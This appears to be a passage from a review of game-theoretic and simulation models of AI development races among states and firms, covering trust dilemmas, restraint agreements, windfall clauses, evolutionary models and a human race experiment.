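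These differences affect whether it makes sense to help a laggard catch up. The case for helping is strongest if the laggard is hostile, already has a system that could cause a disaster, and would use a safer one if it had one. If the laggard has nothing dangerous to deploy, help is more likely to make it harder for the leader to be careful.

If each developer can see the other's progress, a leader can slow down without fearing that its rival is secretly ahead. Tan likewise expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both developers are far from AGI. But near the end, he expects that a laggard will deploy an unsafe system in self-defence if it sees that its rival is about to finish. The laggard gambles for much the same reason as the one in Stafford and colleagues' model. Laboratory experiments can test whether people who fall behind take such gambles. This kind of gamble cannot arise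 in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because neither firm can win outright and a laggard always has time to catch up with a leader that waits.

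## Models of trust, promises and agreements

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back because each would see the other speed up and could respond. Simpler models show what rivals must believe about each other before restraint makes sense, and which promises could help. Both depend on how four payoffs compare.

### Two games that differ in one payoff

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets R, and if both race, each gets P. If only one races, the racer gets T (the temptation payoff) and the other gets S. The table uses invented numbers and lists the row player's payoff first.

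| | Prisoner's dilemma: rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Trust dilemma: rival holds back | Trust dilemma: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only T differs between the two games. When T is 5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When T is 2, which is less than R, a player does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. This second game is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare. The invented race with a 30% chance of disaster was also a trust dilemma.

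Let q be the chance, in one player's opinion, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is better if

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

In the trust dilemma above, this is true when q is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma the left side is never positive, so no amount of trust is enough.

### How much trust the danger requires

The model by Abraham and colleagues, who work at the research organization RAND, can produce either game. Suppose that the country that gets AGI first receives 100 and the other 20, and that a country that holds back beats one that accelerates 20% of the time. Accelerating then raises a country's expected payoff by 0.3 × 80 = 24, before counting the danger, whatever its rival does. With c again standing for the cost of risky AGI to each country, the payoffs are:

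| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate alone (T) | 74 | 44 |
| Both hold back (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 50 | 20 |
| Hold back alone (S) | 26 | −4 |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is 10 and a trust dilemma when c is 40. The game changes when c reaches 24.

The model also shows how much trust a country needs in order to hold back. A country that accelerates always gains 24, but it loses c only if its rival is holding back, because one accelerating country is enough to endanger both. Holding back is therefore better if q × c is more than 24, where q is the probability that the rival holds back. The country must be more than 60% confident in its rival when c is 40, but only more than 24% confident when c is 100. Greater danger reduces the trust that the countries need to avoid mutual racing, but never rules such racing out.

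Abraham and colleagues do not estimate c or the value of coming first, so they do not say which of the two games the United States and China are playing.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that well-informed states face a trust dilemma over artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than people at nearly every mental task. They accept two premises that people use to argue that the United States should race: that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. But they argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous, even for a state that races alone.

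If ASI could defeat a nuclear power, other nuclear powers would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They might not attack if they did not understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the second premise. They might also hold back if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale, or if they expected to win themselves, in which case the project's victory is far from certain.

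A state that finished the project might lose control of the system it built. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow too fast for any rival to keep up, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

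Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with payoffs to a state of 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine.

They also show how such a state might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of ASI if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build ASI. It would wait if it thought China's chance of building ASI was below 10%.

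### Where the two analyses part

Restraint means different things in the two analyses. In RAND's model, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, so if both hold back, they still race, but more slowly and safely, and each has an even chance of coming second. In Katzke and Futerman's game, restraint means that nobody builds ASI. If coming second would leave a state at the winner's mercy, a slower race offers much less security than a ban.

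The analyses also differ on why states want to win. In RAND's model, the prize includes new markets and influence over technical standards, which are worth having even if no rival is a threat. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival, so a state gains little from racing against a rival that has stopped. A state that wanted to dominate others might still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint.

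Both analyses assume that the two states assess the danger in the same way, although RAND lists differing perceptions as a subject for later work. The assumption matters because a government that is confident its engineers can control ASI may see a prisoner's dilemma and race. Its rival may see a trust dilemma but will race too if it knows what the first government believes, so it is not enough for one side to be well informed.

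In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They lower P to 1 because a race would increase the risk of catastrophe, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower T to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not be enough for domination.

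They write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than restraint. Against a rival that holds back, both choices yield 3, and against one that races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0. Any doubt that the rival will hold back is therefore a reason to race. The game is a trust dilemma only if T, the payoff from racing alone, is below 3. It would be if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtracted some of the risk of catastrophe from T as well as from the payoff for mutual racing. Katzke and Futerman's argument supports subtracting it from T, but assumes the decisive advantage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt.

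Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too. They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival were certain to. They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. A state that agreed might prefer S to P, and would then hold back even against a racing rival.

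### Playing again, and noticing late

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough to produce restraint, but the threat of future punishment may be. If the rivals play repeatedly, each can adopt a grim trigger strategy, in which it holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races forever. A developer that cheats gets T in each of the L rounds before its rival reacts, and P in every round after that.

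Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. The first L rounds then make up a share 1 − δᴸ of the total weight, and all later rounds make up δᴸ. Mutual restraint is worth R in every round, so neither player gains by cheating if

R ≥ (1 − δᴸ)T + δᴸP,

which simplifies to

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. The weight on the next round must therefore be at least:

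| Rounds before the rival reacts (L) | Smallest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Players with δ = 0.9 can sustain restraint if they detect cheating within six rounds, but not if detection takes seven. Slower detection lets a cheat profit for longer before the same punishment begins, so it matters a great deal whether developers can observe each other's conduct.

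The formula also works for a prize that someone can win only once. In a second model by Abraham and colleagues, the countries choose a speed in every round, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each. If they earn nothing before AGI arrives and do not discount the future, δ is simply the chance that the race continues to another round. When c is 10, the payoffs of 74, 60 and 50 give a threshold of 14/24, or about 0.58. The longest delay that restraint can survive is then:

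| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Longest delay before the rival reacts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 26 rounds |
| 10% | 5 rounds |
| 30% | 1 round |
| 50% | Restraint fails even with a delay of one round |

Agreements are therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. If it seems close, a country that cheats may win before the other can punish it. Agreements would be even harder to sustain if both countries knew exactly when the race would end. In the last round, both would race regardless of what had happened before, so neither could punish cheating in the round before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both would race from the start. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive prevents this.

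In the full version of the model, countries also earn income before AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, this income matters most, and the grim trigger can sustain restraint only if the countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate. That condition is hard to meet if faster development also produces better products to sell.

The grim trigger is also fragile if players make mistakes. If false alarms occur in 2% of rounds, the agreement is more likely than not to break down within 35 rounds, even if nobody cheats. A shorter punishment would let the players recover but would deter cheating less. Even when restraint can be sustained, permanent racing is still an equilibrium, so the players need some way to settle on restraint.

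### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. Each factor corresponds to a term in the condition for holding back.

| Factor | Meaning | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A company expects others to cooperate | High q |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is valuable | High R |
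| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | High S |
| Low advantage | Exploiting others' cooperation gains little | Low T |
| Shared downside | Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates | Low P |

Building trust helps in a trust dilemma, but in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma it has no effect unless something else lowers T or raises R. A fine for breaking a common safety standard, for example, would lower T.

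Racing remains dominant in a single round of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game even when the payoff from mutual racing, P, falls from 2 to 1. But if the same players meet repeatedly and detect cheating after one round, the lower payoff makes punishment more severe, so the minimum discount factor δ needed to sustain cooperation falls from one half to one third.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

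*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes a pact that gives a laggard a reason to stop racing. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing transformative AI, a breakthrough so large that it ends the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to use civilian nuclear technology.

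In the model, two states accumulate knowledge through research. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, and any research could cause an accident that harms both states. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both return to racing permanently.

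The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard receives a steady supply of knowledge without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard uses only technology that the leader has already tested.

According to the abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, when the stakes are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one worked example, the pact succeeds only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. A leader three or more discoveries ahead has too little to fear, so it keeps its knowledge to itself.

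Lower stakes can make the pact impossible. If the cost of losing the race in this example falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader never does. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing with or without a pact. If they are worth too much, no gap is suitable, because both states want to make the discoveries themselves.

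It may seem simpler for the leader to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the gap then grows with each discovery, until the leader is so far ahead that it can stop paying without having to fear the laggard's return. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten the leader, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. (For some other values in the model, however, payments work and knowledge sharing does not.)

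The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is Stafford and Trager's main historical example. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the final text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The example is disputed. Stafford and Trager cite one historian who denies that the treaty was such a bargain, and several studies that found that countries receiving civilian assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

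The pact also requires the laggard to accept that it will lose. If the laggard expects the winner to dominate it, as Katzke and Futerman assume, it will accept only when it is too far behind to have much hope of winning. By then, the leader may no longer see any need for a deal.

### Sharing the winner's profits

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed spreading the benefits of AI through a windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to the 2013 race model and examines when companies would want to sign it.

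Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how much the companies dislike the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Companies then behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

instead of e. Suppose that e is 0.5, the leader is 0.2 ahead and everyone knows it. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the companies pledge half of the prize and d is 0.2, their enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.72. The donation reduces the value of winning by 10%, but the leader's expected payoff still rises from 0.40 to 0.65, because the prize is much more likely to survive. The loser's expected payoff also rises, from 0.20 to 0.47.

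Companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. Before they know their capabilities, they would pledge the whole prize if d is at most one minus their expected payoff without a clause. With e = 1, µ = 3 and public information during the race, this limit is 0.65 for two companies and 0.91 for five. Five companies would therefore sign even if they considered the donation almost as bad as a disaster.

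A company that refused to sign would still benefit from its rivals' pledges, so the paper proposes that the clause take effect only after every competitor has signed. This removes the advantage of staying out but lets any one company block the agreement.

The paper argues that companies would rarely want to leave the agreement once they learned each other's capabilities. This seems too strong. A leader that would take full precautions anyway gains nothing from the clause but must give away part of its prize. In the paper's typical race, with two developers, e = 0.5 and µ = 2, the leader is far enough ahead to do so 56% of the time. Its departure would cancel the donations, though it would not make the race more dangerous in the model. The winner might also refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with such large profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

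### Promises that rivals cannot check

A public promise helps only if the state that makes it would lose something by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman think that a state that broke its word might lose credibility, but that no realistic penalty would be large enough to deter it when its survival is at stake. They therefore rely more on verification, which does not change the payoffs but lets each state see that the other is holding back.

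Inspectors who check whether a state is complying may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off from research on arms control, which suggests that treaties work best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not used throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they argue that an ASI project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. States could also keep such data centres separate from the computers that run military AI.

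The argument depends on ASI projects remaining large and visible. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could train ASI across many small sites or with much less computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced systems without large data centres. If they are right, verification could help for a time, but a treaty that relied on counting data centres would weaken every year.

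Stafford and Trager find that some pacts can hold even when the leader cannot detect secret research by the laggard. Cheating is unattractive to the laggard if transformative AI is probably far away or accidents are frequent or severe, because it would be paying for research while already receiving knowledge for free. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the pact can instead require it to share something on a fixed schedule. But these pacts work only for some parameter values, and secret research becomes more tempting as transformative AI gets closer.

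These games of restraint also leave out newcomers, since they all have only two players. In RAND's model, if a third country accelerated outside a pact, the members would bear the cost c whether or not they held back, so they would lose their reason for restraint.

Trust is harder to achieve when it has to extend to every developer. Suppose that a developer will hold back only if it is 60% confident that nobody else is racing, as in the example with c = 40. A developer with one rival meets this threshold if it is 90% confident that the rival will hold back. With five rivals, each trusted equally, it does not, because the chance that all five hold back is only 59%, assuming that they decide independently.

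## Computer simulations of populations of developers

In a race with many developers, each may find it hard to work out what all the others will do. Models based on evolutionary game theory don't require players to do this. Each player in a population follows a fixed strategy, meets others at random to play a game, and occasionally compares payoffs with another player. The better the other player is doing, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Successful strategies therefore spread even if no player understands why they work.

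Copying is imperfect. Under the usual rule, a player that earns f copies one that earns g with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − f))),

the same logistic curve that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for luck. Here β measures how closely players follow earnings. If the other player earns 20 more, the chance of copying it is 88% when β is 0.1, but only 55% when β is 0.01. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. If they do this rarely, the whole population follows a single strategy most of the time, until somebody tries another and it either dies out or takes over. Researchers calculate how likely each takeover is, and from that the share of time the population spends on each strategy.

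### A race run in steps

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts applied this method to AI in *To regulate or not*. In their basic game, two developers from the population race to complete W development steps and win a prize, B. At each step, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is s times as fast (s is a speed here, not a safety level), so a developer that always works unsafely finishes in W/s steps. Developers that finish together share the prize. A developer that always works unsafely has a chance p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that chance.

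A developer can follow one of three strategies. Under *always safe* or *always unsafe*, it takes the same kind of step every time. Under *conditionally safe*, it starts with a safe step and then copies its rival's previous step.

In the main example, W is 100, B is 10,000, s is 1.5 and the population has 100 developers. At each step, the two rivals share a market income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and safe work costs 1. These amounts are small compared with the prize because the race is so short. Two safe developers take 100 steps and get 5,000 each, or 50 per step. An unsafe developer beats a safe one in 67 steps and takes the whole prize, which is 150 per step if no disaster happens and 150(1 − p) on average. Two unsafe developers average 75(1 − p) each per step.

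The table gives average earnings per step from the prize alone. The last two columns show what each strategy earns if half of the population is safe and half is unsafe.

| Chance of disaster (p) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe, in an even mix | Unsafe, in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 25 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 25 | 34 |
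| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 25 | 11 |

A safe population earns more than an unsafe one if B/(2W) is greater than (1 − p)sB/(2W), which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe work tends to spread depends on the even mix. In a large population, the strategy that earns more there is the one more likely to take over from the other. Safe developers earn B/(2W) against each other and nothing against unsafe ones. Unsafe developers earn (1 − p)sB/W against safe ones and half of that against each other. Safe work therefore comes out ahead if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

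p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, the population would earn more if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads. At p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a single unsafe developer in a safe population takes over about two-thirds of the time, while a single safe developer in an unsafe population has almost no chance of taking over.

The band contains both games from the theory of trust. The race is a prisoner's dilemma up to p = 0.67 and a trust dilemma above that. The trust dilemma has two equilibria, and the copying model predicts which one to expect. At p = 0.7, safe work has the higher payoff only when more than about 82% of the population is already safe, so the population spends most of its time unsafe.

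Conditional safety makes no difference in a short race because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first step. In the model, that lead is enough to win the whole prize even if the other developer speeds up at once. Retaliation therefore comes too late, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Inside and outside the band

*To regulate or not* concludes that intervention is justified only in the middle band. At p = 0.6, a rule that made everyone work safely would raise each developer's earnings from 30 to 50. At p = 0.9, the rule would change little, because safe work spreads without it. At p = 0.2, the rule would cut earnings from 60 to 50.

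That last result depends on measuring earnings per step, which makes a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast worth 1.5 times as much, as if the developers started another race as soon as one ended. If there is instead only one prize and a short delay hardly matters, two unsafe developers average 5,000(1 − p) each, which is less than the 5,000 that two safe developers average, however small the risk. Safety is then always better for the group, but it spreads only if p is above two thirds, and there is no low-risk zone in which a safety rule does harm.

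The model also leaves out most of the harm to others. In a supplement, Han and his co-authors let a disaster wipe out the safe rival's earnings too, and the thresholds for a short race stay the same. This is a weak test, since a safe developer that has lost the race has few earnings to lose. If a disaster also cost each developer an extra sum equal to the prize, the thresholds would fall from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.11 and 0.47. Harm to the public would lower the first threshold further. The warning about over-regulation is therefore most convincing for repeated races in which failures mainly hurt the firm responsible.

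### When the prize is far away

If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, far less than the market income of 4. Two safe developers each earn 1 per step after paying for safety, and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − p), so the population earns more from safe work only if p is above 0.5. But conditionally safe developers tend to displace unsafe ones once p is above 0.25, because a lead of one step is worth almost nothing in such a long race. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers therefore tend to work safely even though they would all earn more if they all worked unsafely, and *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging them to take risks.

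This gap between 0.25 and 0.5 arises because the model leaves the risk of disaster out of the payoff of a conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival. That is inconsistent with the model's assumption that a developer's risk rises with its share of unsafe steps, since the conditionally safe developer works unsafely in every step but the first. If its payoff included the same risk as its rival's, conditional safety would spread only when p was above 0.5, which is also where safety becomes better for the group.

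Close monitoring can also make developers too careful in the model. An unsafe developer that is found out earns nothing for that step, and a safe rival gets the whole market. If the chance of being found out is 60%, safe work spreads even when p is zero, although an unsafe population would earn more as long as p was below about 0.22. In that range, less monitoring would raise the developers' earnings. The model does not cover whether it would benefit their customers.

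### More than two in each race

In the version with N developers per race, a safe population still does better than an unsafe one when p exceeds 1 − 1/s. The threshold above which safe work spreads becomes

1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For two developers, N × H is 3 and the earlier formula returns. With s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.88 with three, 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten.

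A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then takes the whole prize. If all the developers are safe, they share the prize, so each gets less in a larger group. The range of risks at which intervention is needed therefore widens as the group grows, until it covers nearly every risk above one in three. In the market models, risk also rises with the number of developers, but for other reasons.

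In a long race, more developers also make safe work less attractive to the group, because each one pays for its own precautions while the market stays the same size. Suppose the market is worth 6 per step, precautions cost each developer 1 per step and nobody monitors. Safe work is then better for the group when p is above 0.33 with two developers, and above 0.83 with five. A real industry might avoid some of this cost by sharing tests and safety research.

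### Developers with many rivals

A few developers compete in many markets, while most compete in only one or two. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu and colleagues, represents this with networks in which each developer races against its neighbours, adds up its earnings and sometimes copies a neighbour. The simulations compare a population of 100 developers who all race against one another, a grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each, and networks of 1,000 developers that average four links per developer but include a few highly connected hubs. Each result for the networks with hubs is an average over 25 runs on each of ten networks.

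The grid gives almost the same results as the fully mixed population. In the networks with hubs, unsafe work is much less common across the middle band, though it doesn't disappear. It is rarest when a developer's neighbours also tend to be linked to one another.

A hub's influence on its neighbours can explain this. When p = 0.6, a hub with 20 neighbours earns 1,200 per step if it works unsafely while they work safely, so they copy it and its earnings fall to 600. If the hub and its neighbours all work safely, it earns 1,000, which gives the neighbours a reason to stay safe.

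Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. At p = 0.5, this sharply reduced unsafe work among the others. At p = 0.1, where unsafe work earns more for the group, it fell more gradually. In a race of a million steps, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub was usually enough to make all 1,000 safe, even where taking risks would have earned more. In a fully mixed population, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential developers.

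However, a hub in these simulations runs many separate two-developer races, each with its own full prize. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, most of the benefit disappeared. The result therefore depends on developers copying whoever earns the most in total, and it is weak evidence about a race in which everyone competes for a single prize.

### Penalties and voluntary promises

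In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) modelled safe developers who can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to share research. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher, but it can work even if it slows both equally. If it brings both to a halt, punishers tend to displace unsafe developers throughout the middle band. But penalties that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress unsafe work at low risk, where the group earns more from unsafe work than from safe work. Rewards that speed up safe rivals avoid this problem but usually reduce unsafe work less within the band. Few developers go on giving rewards, because others can accept them and give nothing back.

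A regulator that wanted to punish unsafe work only inside the band would need to know p and s, which are hard to estimate before a technology is in wide use. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers choose whether to be liable to penalties. Before each race, two developers can agree to work safely, and only a developer that breaks such an agreement faces a penalty. The population can contain five strategies:

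| Strategy | Agrees to be safe? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Works safely if the rival also agrees, otherwise unsafely; punishes cheats |
| Non-punishing signer | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely |
| Open refuser | No | Works unsafely |
| Safe refuser | No | Works safely |

A signer works unsafely against an open refuser from the first step, so the refuser gets no lead. At p = 0.6, two signers earn 50 each, while any race with an open refuser yields 30 each, so signing spreads. At p = 0.2, two signers still earn 50 each, but races with refusers yield 60 each, so refusing spreads. If agreements cost little to make, signing starts to spread when p rises above 1 − 1/s, without any developer having to calculate that threshold. Safety also becomes better for the group at that point.

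The simulations used 100 developers, 100 steps, a prize of 10,000, s = 1.5 and β = 1. A penalty cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and cut the punisher's speed, which was normally 1, by either 0.3 or 1. Open refusers dominated at low risk, punishing signers in the lower part of the middle band, and safe refusers above that. When developers had no option to agree, penalties that slowed the punisher by 0.3 suppressed unsafe work in much of the low-risk zone, while those that slowed the punisher by 1 left it common in much of the middle band. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when an outside institution imposed the penalties.

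These agreements depend on discovering a cheat after one step, while it can still lose the race. When the penalty stops the punisher completely, some cheats survive. A signer also needs to know before the race whether its rival has agreed. The simulations cover only agreements between two developers, so they do not show what signers should do when most of their rivals agree and one refuses.

### What copying adds, and where it fails

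Simulations can include more players and more kinds of player than most equilibrium models can handle. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) has separate populations of developers, users, regulators and media commentators, whose members copy only others in their own population. Simulations can also include mistakes. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a related model of users' trust in AI systems, notes that errors in copying can substantially change the outcome in a finite population.

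Copying and calculation sometimes lead to the same prediction. For a simplified version of a laboratory game based on the race in steps, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that the strategies favoured by copying match the Nash equilibria, so the conclusion holds whether developers copy or calculate.

Copying poorly describes how developers would learn about a rare or final catastrophe. The developers in these models compare average earnings that already include losses from disasters, as if they had watched many races, but real developers may see only one. A bad enough disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. At p = 0.6, an unsafe winner escapes disaster 40% of the time, and an onlooker then sees it earn 150 per step while its careful rival earns nothing.

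The frontier of AI also has only a few large firms, far fewer than the simulated population of 100. The threshold of 0.78 assumes a large population, in which one developer's win barely affects the average earnings of the others. In a small population, a win noticeably lowers that average, which makes the rival's strategy look worse. With s = 1.5 and two developers in each race, safe work tends to spread only if p is above 0.83 in a population of six and above 0.90 in a population of three. With only two developers who copy whoever earns more, unsafe work is favoured unless disaster is certain. Firms that looked ahead could avoid this, since each could see that its rival would copy its unsafe work and leave both worse off.

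## Experiments with people and language models

Simulated developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. Researchers can test whether people behave similarly by paying them to play a race, and can give the same race to language models. The stakes are small and the rules are simple, but these experiments show choices that a modeller did not assume in advance.

### A race between strangers

The most direct evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paired them anonymously. Each person played a company. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each then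 saw the other's choice, earnings, risk and progress.

A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds and nobody knew which would be the last. Each round paid a small income, shown here with the row player's first:

| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

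The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. A winner could lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of ending with nothing. A company that came second kept its round income however often it had chosen Unsafe.

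### What the payoffs favour

Suppose that each company either always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. Its average earnings are then:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If the maximum risk is p, two Safe companies earn 59 each, and one that switched to Unsafe would earn 121.6 × (1 − p), so mutual Safe play is a Nash equilibrium if p is at least 0.515. Two Unsafe companies earn 68 × (1 − p) each, and one that switched to Safe would earn 5.4, so mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium if p is at most 0.921. Between these thresholds, which include the 60% and 90% races, both equilibria exist and the race is a trust dilemma. In the 10% race, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the other company does, and two Unsafe companies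 earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

In the 60% race, Safe has the higher expected payoff only if a company believes its rival is more than 68% likely to play Safe. In the 90% race, a 3% chance is enough. People who compared these two strategies should therefore choose Safe much more often in the 90% race.

The comparison changes if companies can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. A company whose rival always chooses Safe can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this carries a 10% risk and earns about 99 on average instead of 59. Always choosing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium once such strategies are available. Of the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse, only starting Safe and then copying the rival's last choice forms an equilibrium with itself when the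 maximum risk is 90%.

A company that copies in this way stays half a step behind a rival that always chooses Unsafe for the whole race. In a nine-round race at 90%, it keeps 16.6 units, while the winner averages 11.8 because it usually loses everything. Coming second can therefore be better, though it would not be if a disaster harmed both companies.

### The planned tests found no effect

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also measured people's general attitude to risk beforehand, using a choice between six gambles, and expected it to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither hypothesis.

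From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% condition and 56.4% in the 90% condition. The margin of error for the difference is about ±6 percentage points, or somewhat more because the members of a pair affect each other. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, although the payoffs favor caution much more strongly at 90%.

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% race, in which participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. A simple comparison with either of the other groups gives p = 0.049, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Here p is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if risk had no effect. But the difference is not significant in an analysis that accounts for the pairs and for participants' age, sex and nationality. The caption of one figure in the paper reverses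 the direction of the difference.

The groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that people behave differently when the risk is very low, and no evidence that they distinguish a high risk from a very high one.

### Responding to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. An exploratory search can suggest new hypotheses, but it can also find patterns that arose by chance. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. They ran the full analysis twice, once without and once with each participant's first-round choice as a factor.

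| Factor | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
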